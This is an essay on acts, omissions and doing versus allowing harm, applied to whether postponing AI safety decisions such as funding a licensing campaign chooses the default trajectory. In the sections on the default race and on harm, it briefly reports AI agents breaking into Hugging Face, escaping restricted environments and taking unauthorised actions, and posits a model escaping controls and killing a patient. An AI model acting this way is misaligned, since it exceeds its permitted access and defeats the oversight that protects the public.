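# Acts, omissions and whether postponing AI safety decisions chooses the default

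## What postponing a decision means, and when it can choose an outcome

In ethics, an act is something a person does, and an omission is not doing some particular thing the person could have done. Philosophers disagree about whether harm that follows an omission counts for as much as harm that follows an act. The disagreement bears on euthanasia, on what the rich owe the poor, and on decisions about artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI systems of the day, which is called frontier development. Governments, funders and the companies themselves have to decide which safety measures to require, fund or adopt. They often postpone, which means leaving the decision open for now, whether or not they have set a date for making it. Their usual reason is that they do not yet understand enough, and development continues while they learn. The default trajectory is what people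 expect to happen if a given actor does not intervene. Critics of postponement hold that an actor who waits has in effect chosen that trajectory.

In a hypothetical case, a coalition asks a foundation to fund a campaign for a law requiring companies to get a licence before training a frontier model. Some of the foundation's staff want to fund the campaign now. Others want to pay first for a 12-month study of whether licensing would reduce the danger, since it might instead shelter the largest companies from competitors or send training abroad. The foundation can afford both, but doing the study first would delay the campaign by a year. The foundation does not train models or pass laws itself.

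Such a campaign would have a precedent. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a model bill for regulating frontier AI. The group's director, writing as Mass_Driver, describes it in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). The bill would have covered models based partly on how much computation was used to train them, and an Office of Standards would have updated the thresholds as the technology changed.

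### Four kinds of waiting, and two kinds of delay

The foundation could "wait" in at least four ways. It could refuse, perhaps by saying "not yet" without meaning it. It could leave the application open without a date. It could leave it open until a date, such as the first board meeting after the researchers report. Or it could study the question while taking interim steps, such as paying the coalition to draft the bill and keep its staff together. The first is a decision, and the other three are postponements. But someone who saw only the foundation's accounts could not tell a refusal from a postponement without a date, because in both cases the coalition gets nothing this year and has no reason to expect anything next year. A date lets the coalition plan and hold the foundation to its commitment. Interim steps do more, because they change the default trajectory while the main question stays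 open. The Center for AI Policy partly took this approach. In a discussion below the essay, Mass_Driver explains that the group's main strategy was to have legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis, though it also urged Congress to pass the bill at once.

People also speak of "delay" without saying what they would delay. Delaying AI development means that companies train or release models later. Delaying a safety decision means that a rule, a grant or a precaution stays unsettled, which can bring development forward. If a legislature puts off licensing, a training run that regulators might have held up for months goes ahead. Governments sometimes make this link deliberately. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (February 2026), mention President Trump's executive order against state AI rules, which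 was issued in the name of national competitiveness. But if a government puts off paying for a safety technique that developers need before they can release a product, it may slow them down, and a foundation's grant affects training runs only indirectly. Still, someone who wants slower AI development cannot assume that postponing safety decisions will help.

### James's forced option

The best-known argument that waiting can be a choice comes from William James's *The Will to Believe* (1896), a work in the philosophy of religion. James calls a decision between two hypotheses an option. An option is forced when the chooser cannot avoid taking one side. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is avoidable, because one can stay at home. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because a person who doesn't decide goes without it. An option is momentous when the opportunity is unique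 and the stake is large. James's example is an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole, where a man who declines misses the prize as surely as a man who tries and fails. An option is trivial when the chance will come again, when little is at stake, or when the chooser can reverse the decision if it proves unwise.

James argues that leaving a question open is itself a decision, "attended with the same risk of losing the truth", when the option is forced and momentous, both hypotheses seem live possibilities to the chooser, and evidence cannot settle it. He compares the religious sceptic to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not perfectly sure she will prove an angel once they marry. The man cuts himself off from her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

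Almost every question of timing is forced in the purely logical sense, since the foundation either funds the campaign this year or does not, and the same is true of repainting its offices. The marriage example is persuasive because the man hesitates indefinitely and the opportunity disappears while he waits. A week's hesitation would lose him nothing unless the woman was about to leave town. For decisions about AI, the useful test is therefore whether the opportunity will end before the answer arrives, and whether any interim step would keep it open. If the legislature will consider licensing this session and then not for a decade, a foundation that commissions a 12-month study has declined to fund the campaign in time, even if it records the decision as postponed. If the same bill comes back every spring, the study delays the campaign by a year, and the foundation faces an ordinary trade-off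 between that delay and option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

A postponement is trivial in James's sense of a reversible decision only if its effects, as well as the board's resolution, can be undone without unacceptable loss. The board can reverse its decision to wait at any meeting, but it cannot recover a lost legislative session or recall a model whose developer has already published it for anyone to copy.

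James thought it wise to suspend judgement on scientific questions to avoid mistakes, because the facts of nature stay the same while people investigate them. Even in human affairs, he wrote, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none, though he made an exception for judges, who must rule on the best evidence they have. But he also described facts that depend on someone acting first. A few robbers can loot a train full of individually brave passengers, because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins him. The foundation's study could involve both kinds of fact. The foundation's grants do not affect whether a particular test detects a dangerous capability in a particular model, but they may heavily affect whether legislators and other funders would back licensing. If researchers report after 12 months that the campaign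 has little support, they may partly be measuring the effect of the foundation's own absence.

James's case differs from the foundation's because he was writing about belief, and the foundation can fund a campaign without believing that it will work; a 40 per cent chance might be enough. But people still act while they suspend belief, and James observes in passing that someone who waits for proof of religion lives more or less as if it were false. Similarly, the foundation keeps its money out of the campaign during the study, just as it would if its staff were certain that licensing was useless.

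### Three claims inside one slogan

A postponement can therefore settle an outcome. Whether the person who postponed is then to blame in the way an agent would be is a separate question, which calls for a distinction between doing and allowing harm. Doing harm means bringing it about, while allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. This distinction does not always match the one between acts and omissions, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrate. An actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up seems to do harm through inaction. A donor who telephones an attorney to cancel a direct debit, so that a child starves, seems to allow harm through action. Philosophers dispute both classifications.

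People may misjudge such cases through what psychologists call omission bias and status quo bias. Omission bias is judging harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action, or preferring inaction for that reason, without good grounds. Status quo bias is preferring the present state because it is the present state. The two biases can favour different choices. If the foundation had paid the coalition every year and a renewal needed a signature, status quo bias would favour signing, while omission bias would favour letting the grant lapse if the staff feared harm either way.

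People who say that "not deciding is deciding" tend to make three claims at once: that postponing the decision changes what happens, that what happens is bad, and that whoever postponed is as responsible for it as they would be for an action. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Suppose the foundation takes its 12 months, and a licensing law passes a year late with a slightly different threshold, but no one is less safe as a result. The postponement changed what happened but did no harm, and the foundation had promised the coalition nothing, so it is not responsible for the threshold as though it had written the clause. Suppose instead that the legislature would have rejected the bill however much the foundation spent, and that an unlicensed model later does great damage. The postponement did not change that outcome, and it would be odd to hold the foundation responsible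 as if it had trained the model.

In a different sort of case, only the claim about answerability is true. Say an AI company's rules treat a release as approved unless its safety officer objects by Friday. She wants the release to go ahead, so she says nothing. Her silence makes no difference, because the chief executive would have overruled a refusal, and the model turns out to be harmless. She is still as answerable for the release as if she had signed the approval form.

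The fact that the model would have gone out anyway does not excuse the officer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Frances Howard-Snyder, in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but that does not make Franz's wrong any smaller. Because Franz acts, his case cannot show that people who merely postpone are responsible to the same degree, but it does show that "it would have happened anyway" is no general excuse. "I did nothing" is no general excuse either, since a person who never waters the houseplants is responsible when they die. But being responsible for their deaths is a weaker claim than being as responsible as if one had poisoned them, and the slogan depends on the stronger claim.

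Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision", and they compare those who would delay rules until there is less uncertainty to people who let pollution run its course before cleaning up. They also admit that lawmakers who act early may focus on the wrong risk. In the first years of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. But they reject the choice between bad rules and inaction because it assumes that legislators can act only once, when in fact they can revise a rule as they learn more.

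This is a good reply to anyone who treats regulation as a forced and momentous option, since a rule that can change later makes acting now less final. Its strength depends on whether rules are actually revised, and for the right reasons. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that governing institutions favour stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence turns against them. The European Commission prompted their article by announcing that it would amend the EU's AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, and commentators attributed this to pressure from Washington rather than to anything the Commission had learned. The argument has a modest practical use for the foundation, since the coalition could campaign for a licensing law with a built-in review, and the staff would then need less certainty before backing it. It doesn't settle whether a body that waits is as much to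 blame as one that passes a bad rule.

### The charge that strategy research replaces action

Study is the easiest form of postponement to defend, and some advocates think that people working on AI governance have defended it for too long. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Mass_Driver estimates that the United States has three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and calls the ratio backwards. The essay rejects three reasons for holding off on advocacy: that nobody is yet sure which policies would help, that the movement has not learned how to advocate, and that it has too few senior politicians. Against the first, Mass_Driver argues that no further research is needed to see that a company about to deploy a billion-dollar model should at least have to get a second opinion. Mass_Driver also argues that rules will not be easier to write later, because the next wave of the technology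 is likely to arrive before anyone has absorbed the present one.

Charbel-Raphaël, who runs the think tank CeSIA, repeated the charge a year later in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) and gave a similar estimate of about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He grants that research is the right response to open questions, such as whether digital minds could be sentient. But he writes that when people already understand a risk well enough to act on it, "further study becomes a form of avoidance". He also tells readers to discount his view, since CeSIA does the kind of work he wants funders to support.

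Zershaaneh Qureshi takes up a version of the complaint in 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* (April 2026), a career guide to research on which problems matter most and what future to aim for. She considers whether this research should wait until people have dealt with the threats already in view, and answers that nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent. Today's priorities may turn out not to be problems, and dangers that seem speculative now may arrive suddenly, so she thinks it makes sense for some people to look ahead while most do not. In an older defence, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue more pointedly that people who skip strategy still act on one, an unexamined rule such as "if it seems important, persuade someone influential", and that uninformed action can backfire in ways that are hard to reverse. They also have an interest in this conclusion, since they wrote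 partly to explain why they had founded a strategy research organisation.

These writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Qureshi defends having some researchers in the field, which doesn't justify making a particular grant wait for them. Charbel-Raphaël objects to the proportion of researchers, and to research on questions already settled. The foundation has to decide whether licensing is one of those questions, and it should not be too quick to adopt Mass_Driver's confidence. That confidence rests on the case for some outside check before deployment, which an auditor or an insurer could provide, whereas a licence required before training lets a regulator stop the work altogether. There is therefore room for a real study, but the 12 months are justified only if some possible finding would lead the foundation to turn the campaign down or fund a different one. If the staff would back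 the campaign whatever the researchers reported, the study is avoidance in Charbel-Raphaël's sense. If they would reject it regardless, they have already decided and should tell the coalition.

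## Establishing what happens if nobody decides

If the foundation commissions its study first, the licensing campaign stops for 12 months while AI development continues. To judge that delay, the staff need to estimate how far models are likely to improve during the year, what is already funded or required by law, and what companies and governments will do whether or not the coalition gets its grant. If the study starts in December 2026, the estimate should cover the year to December 2027. A forecast for the next decade is too vague to help, and an impression formed last summer may already be out of date.

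### Capability growth over 12 months

The most quoted measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year, so a modest disagreement about *d* leads to a large one about the year's growth.

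METR's series from 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of about seven months. Anthropic puts the current pace closer to four months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the fastest estimate, 89 days, but that covers only the period since 2024. The foundation could start its arithmetic from the 12 hours that Anthropic gives for its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

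| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Growth over 12 months | What a 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, for 2019 to 2025 | about 3.3 times | 39 hours, or one working week |
| 4 months | Anthropic | 8 times | 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | about 17 times | 206 hours, or five working weeks |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of period. Anthropic also says that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could manage tasks of four minutes. The increase from four minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, which is about one every three months. Comparing those two models therefore gives a rate near the fastest estimate, while measuring from 2019 gives the slowest. The foundation has no strong reason to pick one estimate, and it should check whether it would make the same decision under all three.

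Nobody can yet measure the results in the last column. In May 2026 METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks barely extend that far. A model that completes almost everything in the test has a horizon of at least 16 hours, but nobody can tell from the test whether it is 20 hours or 200. Even on the slowest of the three estimates, the horizon would pass 16 hours within the year.

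Task length isn't a measure of risk either, though people often read it as one. It leaves out who can use a model, what safeguards surround it and how it behaves when a task goes wrong. Supplying one missing step in making a pathogen is a short task, but it could do more damage than a month of bookkeeping. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He has a commercial interest in the idea that careful companies can keep the risk small, but it does seem right that two models with the same horizon can pose very different dangers. An eightfold longer horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean eight times the danger. Longer horizons still matter for licensing, because overseers have fewer chances to catch a mistake when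 a model works alone for days.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, suggests a steadier year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. At that rate, the foundation should expect another improvement over a year roughly as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The time horizon could still be doubling rapidly, because a one-point gain on the index does not correspond to a fixed multiple of the time horizon. But the index gives no sign that progress sped up again during 2026.

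The results people get from the models may change more slowly still. Anthropic concedes that unknown bottlenecks could slow progress, and cites Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. Software development seems to be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This is some comfort to a foundation that worries about sudden economic disruption, but less to one that worries about a model breaking into computer systems, because a break-in doesn't require a product release.

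### Money, laws and political attention

Companies have already committed much of the spending that will drive development in 2027. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the increase over 2025 at 77 per cent. Plans can change, but a company that has bought chips and constructed a building for them loses money if it leaves them idle. Anthropic raised a further $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The foundation's grant would be tiny beside these sums, and making or withholding it would not change them during the study.

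Some legal dates also fall inside the 12 months. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The White House has formed an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a 120-day deadline for its report on AI's risks and opportunities, which falls at the start of February if counted from the announcement on 4 October. The foundation's researchers could use the law as evidence of what regulation does and the report as evidence of what the government is willing to consider. These dates could slip, as several in the EU's AI Act already have.

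Political attention is much harder to predict. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly it can fade. In 2023 the G7 governments produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with provisions on testing for biological threats. Their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", and Britain was still putting off its own AI legislation. By the end of November 2026 interest had returned, at least in Washington. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions there, just as the balance of power is about to shift. A foundation that waits a year may face a more receptive legislature or a much less receptive one, so it would be unwise to plan as if today's conditions will last.

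### Whether the default is a race

People who want action now often assume that companies will spend the year racing one another, and plenty of evidence supports this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

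Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped important work in 2026, more than once. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided workload by workload what could safely resume. Some frontier training stopped for two weeks. OpenAI also held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until it had set higher standards for the environments they run in. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

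A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. In a review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said they had not verified this.

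Similarly, after three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models over the summer and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company then resumed most of that training. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some high-risk environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until it had a better automatic monitor.

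The pause most relevant to a study starting now was not a response to an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

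If every leading developer lost six weeks in the coming year, the horizon would grow by about 6.3 times instead of 8, assuming a four-month doubling time. That is a real reduction, but it leaves most of the growth in place, and Anthropic's own loss will be smaller because its smaller-scale research continues. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can audit the new one, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. It still concludes, fairly it seems, that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

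Calls for a general slowdown have so far produced less than the individual pauses. The July signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the obvious complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. In September, Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours. But the endorsements did not oblige any of them to slow down, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".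 In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders similarly ask for limits on superintelligence but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and does not fill the gap. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. These commitments may make development safer, but none of them limits its speed.

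The sensible forecast is therefore that companies will keep competing, with interruptions that mostly last weeks and that each company begins and ends on its own judgement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and an outsider planning a 12-month wait needs that too. The industry's mood changes too fast to rely on. In mid-August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Five weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The foundation should revise its forecast if a legislature makes some delay compulsory. Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next, which would change the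 forecast for the coming year considerably.

### What one actor's delay changes

Most of the foundation's forecast will come true whether it funds the campaign tomorrow, next December or never. To find the effect of its own delay, it has to compare two futures that differ only in when it decides. The difference between them is its marginal influence, and such influence varies enormously between actors.

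A national legislature usually has the most influence, because it can bind every company in its territory at once. American rules may also slow foreign competitors, though people often object that those competitors would simply carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more. These are one analyst's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, a decision by Congress to postpone regulation also affects Chinese developers.

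A legislature's delay also adds to the time it already needs to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. If drafting, passing and enforcing a law takes two years, a 12-month postponement means waiting three years for it. Kraus warns that governments that do nothing now may later have to act in a hurry, without the institutions or mutual trust that a good response requires.

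A laboratory has almost complete control over its own models and much less over anyone else's. No other organisation can secure its model weights if it postpones doing so, but rivals may take the lead if it postpones training. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it wins the AI race, and 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping and letting a rival win would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Fudan University describes a report that argues, similarly, that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aim, so a pause should be joint, conditional and verifiable.

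This reasoning is weaker when several companies use it. Each may sincerely believe that it is the careful one, and will then treat the others' racing as a fixed fact, though it is part of the reason they race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this complaint about Anthropic, which hopes to pull its competitors towards better safety practices by staying near the front. He thinks the company also pulls them towards superintelligence. The 80 and 60 per cent figures concern stopping altogether, whereas a six-week delay among companies that are a few months apart might not change who is ahead, and could make it easier for a rival to delay too. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), and a delay that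 outsiders could verify would give it some of that knowledge.

A funder's influence depends heavily on who else would pay. Suppose the foundation's staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that another funder will cover the campaign within two months, and that otherwise the campaign must wait the full year. The expected delay is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12, or six months. Suppose also that a campaign this year would raise the chance of a licensing law by five percentage points, and that a two-month delay would do no harm. By waiting, the foundation would then lower the chance of a law by 0.4 × 5, or two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the staff could replace the most important one, the 60 per cent, with a better estimate by telephoning the other funders. They should, because those funders may be counting on the foundation in the same way, in which case 60 per cent is too high.

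A small research group that delays a report by a year may change nothing, especially if others are working on the same question. The delay matters more when the group has something others lack. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could look inside OpenAI's systems, and few outsiders could have replaced them at short notice. An unknown group with an unusual finding about licensing could also matter more than people would expect from its budget, if legislators are about to vote and nobody else has the answer.

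As the case of Franz and Hans showed, having little marginal influence does not by itself excuse anyone.

### Studying and acting at the same time

Researchers accused of holding everyone up can reasonably reply that a community can do several things at once. While one group studies whether licensing works, another can draft the bill and a third can talk to legislators, so the study need not delay anything. The field may still have too many researchers per advocate, but that doesn't show that a particular study has postponed a particular decision. If a university had started the licensing study with its own funds, the coalition would have no grounds for asking it to stop.

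The reply fails when study and action need the same scarce resource, most clearly staff. Gizmodo reports that from April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that the company said this effort would supersede other work, including research, where necessary. The move may well have been justified, but engineers repairing defences can't do other work at the same time. The problem is worse for a small advocacy group, where the person who understands the draft bill may also be the only one who can answer the researchers' questions.

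Money causes the same conflict if a funder can pay for only one project. Limited political attention can cause it too, though this is harder to see in a budget. The study can also delay people who never agreed to wait for it. Legislators have time for only a few AI bills in a session, and a large study in progress gives undecided legislators a respectable reason to wait for the results. Other funders may also hold back if they usually follow the foundation's lead.

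The foundation can afford both the study and the campaign. If it funds the study first, it is choosing to delay the campaign and needs a reason, such as a serious chance that the campaign would do harm before the results arrived. It should also find out whether one programme officer would have to supervise both projects, and whether the coalition's allies in the legislature would treat the study as a signal to stop. If neither is true, the foundation could fund the two together, and the division-of-labour reply would work for it as well as for the university.

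If the foundation does wait, it should be careful about which year it counts as lost. Anthropic plans to begin its next pretraining run in January 2027, and no campaign the foundation funded this month could produce a licensing law in time to stop that run or most of the growth in the table. If a law would take two years to pass and come into force, funding the campaign now might bring one by the end of 2028, and waiting might push it to the end of 2029. The delay could therefore leave unlicensed the training runs that companies start in 2029, when their models will probably be far more capable than any the researchers can examine during the study.

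## Working out whether an actor does, enables or allows the harm

Suppose the foundation waits its 12 months, the licensing law arrives a year late, and in 2029 a company trains a model that a regulator would have stopped. The model escapes its controls and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company, its investors, the legislature and the foundation could each have prevented her death by acting differently, but that doesn't mean they all did the same thing to her. Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing those who did the harm from those who allowed it, and the tests give conflicting results for some of the actors who matter most in AI policy.

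The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing harm from intending it and from making it certain. A driver who runs someone over by accident has still killed her, and a poisoner whose victim dies has killed her even if there was a 20 per cent chance that the poison would fail. So a developer that does harm cannot claim that it only allowed the harm because it meant well or thought an accident unlikely, though either fact may help to excuse the developer. An actor that only allows harm can still be to blame, as parents are when they let their children starve by not feeding them.

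### Tracing the sequence that led to the harm

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, asks how the agent was related to the sequence of events that led to the harm. In her account, an agent does harm by *initiating* the sequence or by *sustaining* it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by *enabling* the sequence, which means removing something that would have halted it, or by *forbearing to prevent* it, which means not taking a step that would have halted it.

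Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, explains the test with a vehicle above a cliff. Someone who pushes the vehicle down the slope initiates its destruction. If it is already rolling and she does not put a rock in its way, she forbears to prevent its destruction. If she kicks a rock out of its path, she enables the destruction. Foot classifies the kick as allowing, even though it is an action.

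Foot at first asked only who had initiated the sequence, and later also asked who had sustained it. Another of Woollard's examples shows why Foot needed the second question. A rockslide has sent a boulder down a tunnel towards a fork, with a man trapped in one branch and nobody in the other. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the boulder towards the man. Jones did not start the boulder rolling, and the man was already in danger, yet Jones seems to kill him. A company seems to be in Jones's position if it takes a model someone else has published and trains it further, until it can do serious damage.

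The test applies to one harm at a time. A king who stabs his queen in the thigh while saving her from choking leaves her better off, but he still does the harm of stabbing her. Likewise, the fact that a developer's models have saved other patients does not show that the developer merely allowed the death in the hospital.

Warren Quinn objected that a person can allow harm even when no threat existed beforehand. A man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man allowed the death, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, replies that the order of events doesn't matter as long as the sequence was independent of the agent in the right way, though it concedes that Foot never explained what the right way is. The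 reply is still useful for the foundation's case, because it means the foundation can allow what a dangerous model does later even though no such model exists when it commissions its study.

### The most direct contribution

On Quinn's (1989) account in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it was an action, and allows harm if that contribution was an inaction. A contribution is indirect if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining another contribution.

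*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a rescue worker who is driving two injured men to hospital when she passes a third man trapped in the path of a boulder. Driving on is an action, but it contributes to the third man's death only because it explains why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is not freeing him, so she allows his death. If the boulder blocked the road and she pushed it towards him to get through, she would kill him. Legislators who spent the session on the budget and never reached the licensing bill resemble the worker who drives past. Their work on the budget matters to the hospital death only because it explains why they passed no law.

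The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one exception that Quinn makes. A passenger is on a train, on her way to save some drowning people. She sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run so that she can reach the others. Quinn holds that she kills the person on the track, even though she has not moved, because the train acts as her agent and takes her where she wants to go. If she had left the train running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, she would only have allowed the death.

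Much of what an AI company does could fall under this exception. A training run can continue for weeks, and a released model can keep earning money, without anyone touching it. If the company discovers a dangerous fault and leaves the model running to protect its revenue, Quinn's reasoning suggests that it does whatever harm follows. If its engineers leave the model running because they are dealing with a worse fault, and would be grateful to anyone who switched it off, they only allow the harm. Outsiders can therefore ask anyone who is waiting whether they would object if somebody else intervened. The foundation's staff would welcome another funder paying for the campaign, but a company in the middle of a profitable training run would probably object.

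Quinn never says what makes something an action, which is a central gap in the account. According to the survey, Jonathan Bennett asked why failing to help someone should not count as an action, and why pushing a boulder should not count as merely the absence of leaving it alone.

### Most of the things the agent could have done

Bennett avoids the difficulty by counting alternatives. An agent does the harm if most of the ways she could have behaved at the time would have avoided it, and allows it if most would have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else she could have done would have spared it. If she instead fails to move a slug out of the path of a car, she lets it die, because only a few of her possible movements would have saved it.

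The standard objection to Bennett's test uses cases about keeping still. If Henry stays motionless, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, while any movement will keep the dust away. The test implies that Henry kills Bill by sitting there. Suppose instead that any movement would trip a motion detector and cause the explosion. If Henry waves his arm, the test implies that he merely allows Bill to die. Most people would say the opposite in both cases. Bennett replied that it takes elaborate arrangements to make keeping still almost the only way for a disaster to happen, so people wrongly assume that keeping still always counts as allowing. He also gave a case in which it does not seem to count as allowing, where someone finds herself sitting on another person's chest and stays put until that person suffocates.

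In software, arrangements like Henry's are easy to make. If a training run continues until somebody types a particular command, most of what the staff could do would leave it running, so on Bennett's test they allow it to continue. If the same run stops every Monday unless somebody renews it, most of what they could do would let it stop, so whoever renews it does the harm that follows. A company could therefore change whether it counts as doing or allowing harm by changing a default setting. This is not a problem for Bennett, who thinks the distinction has no moral weight of its own, but anyone who does give it weight should be reluctant to rely on his test for automated systems.

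### What people normally expect

In her later work, Woollard returned to Foot's sequences and asked whether the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence or only a condition for it. According to Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, she calls a fact "substantial" if it can form part of a sequence. Facts about what happened are substantial, while facts about what did not happen are usually insubstantial unless they are contrary to what people normally take for granted. An agent does harm if a chain of substantial facts runs from the agent's behaviour to the harm, and allows it if the only link passes through an insubstantial fact, such as the absence of a rock from the vehicle's path.

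This explains why the actor who fails to turn up does harm, since audiences take it for granted that he will appear.

Blair objects that people can get used to almost anything. Suppose a woman, fed up with thieves, removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief crashes and dies. Woollard can say that the woman did harm, since people expect cars to have brakes. But if so many owners in the area did the same that nobody was surprised any more, Woollard's account would imply that the woman merely allowed the death, which Blair finds hard to believe.

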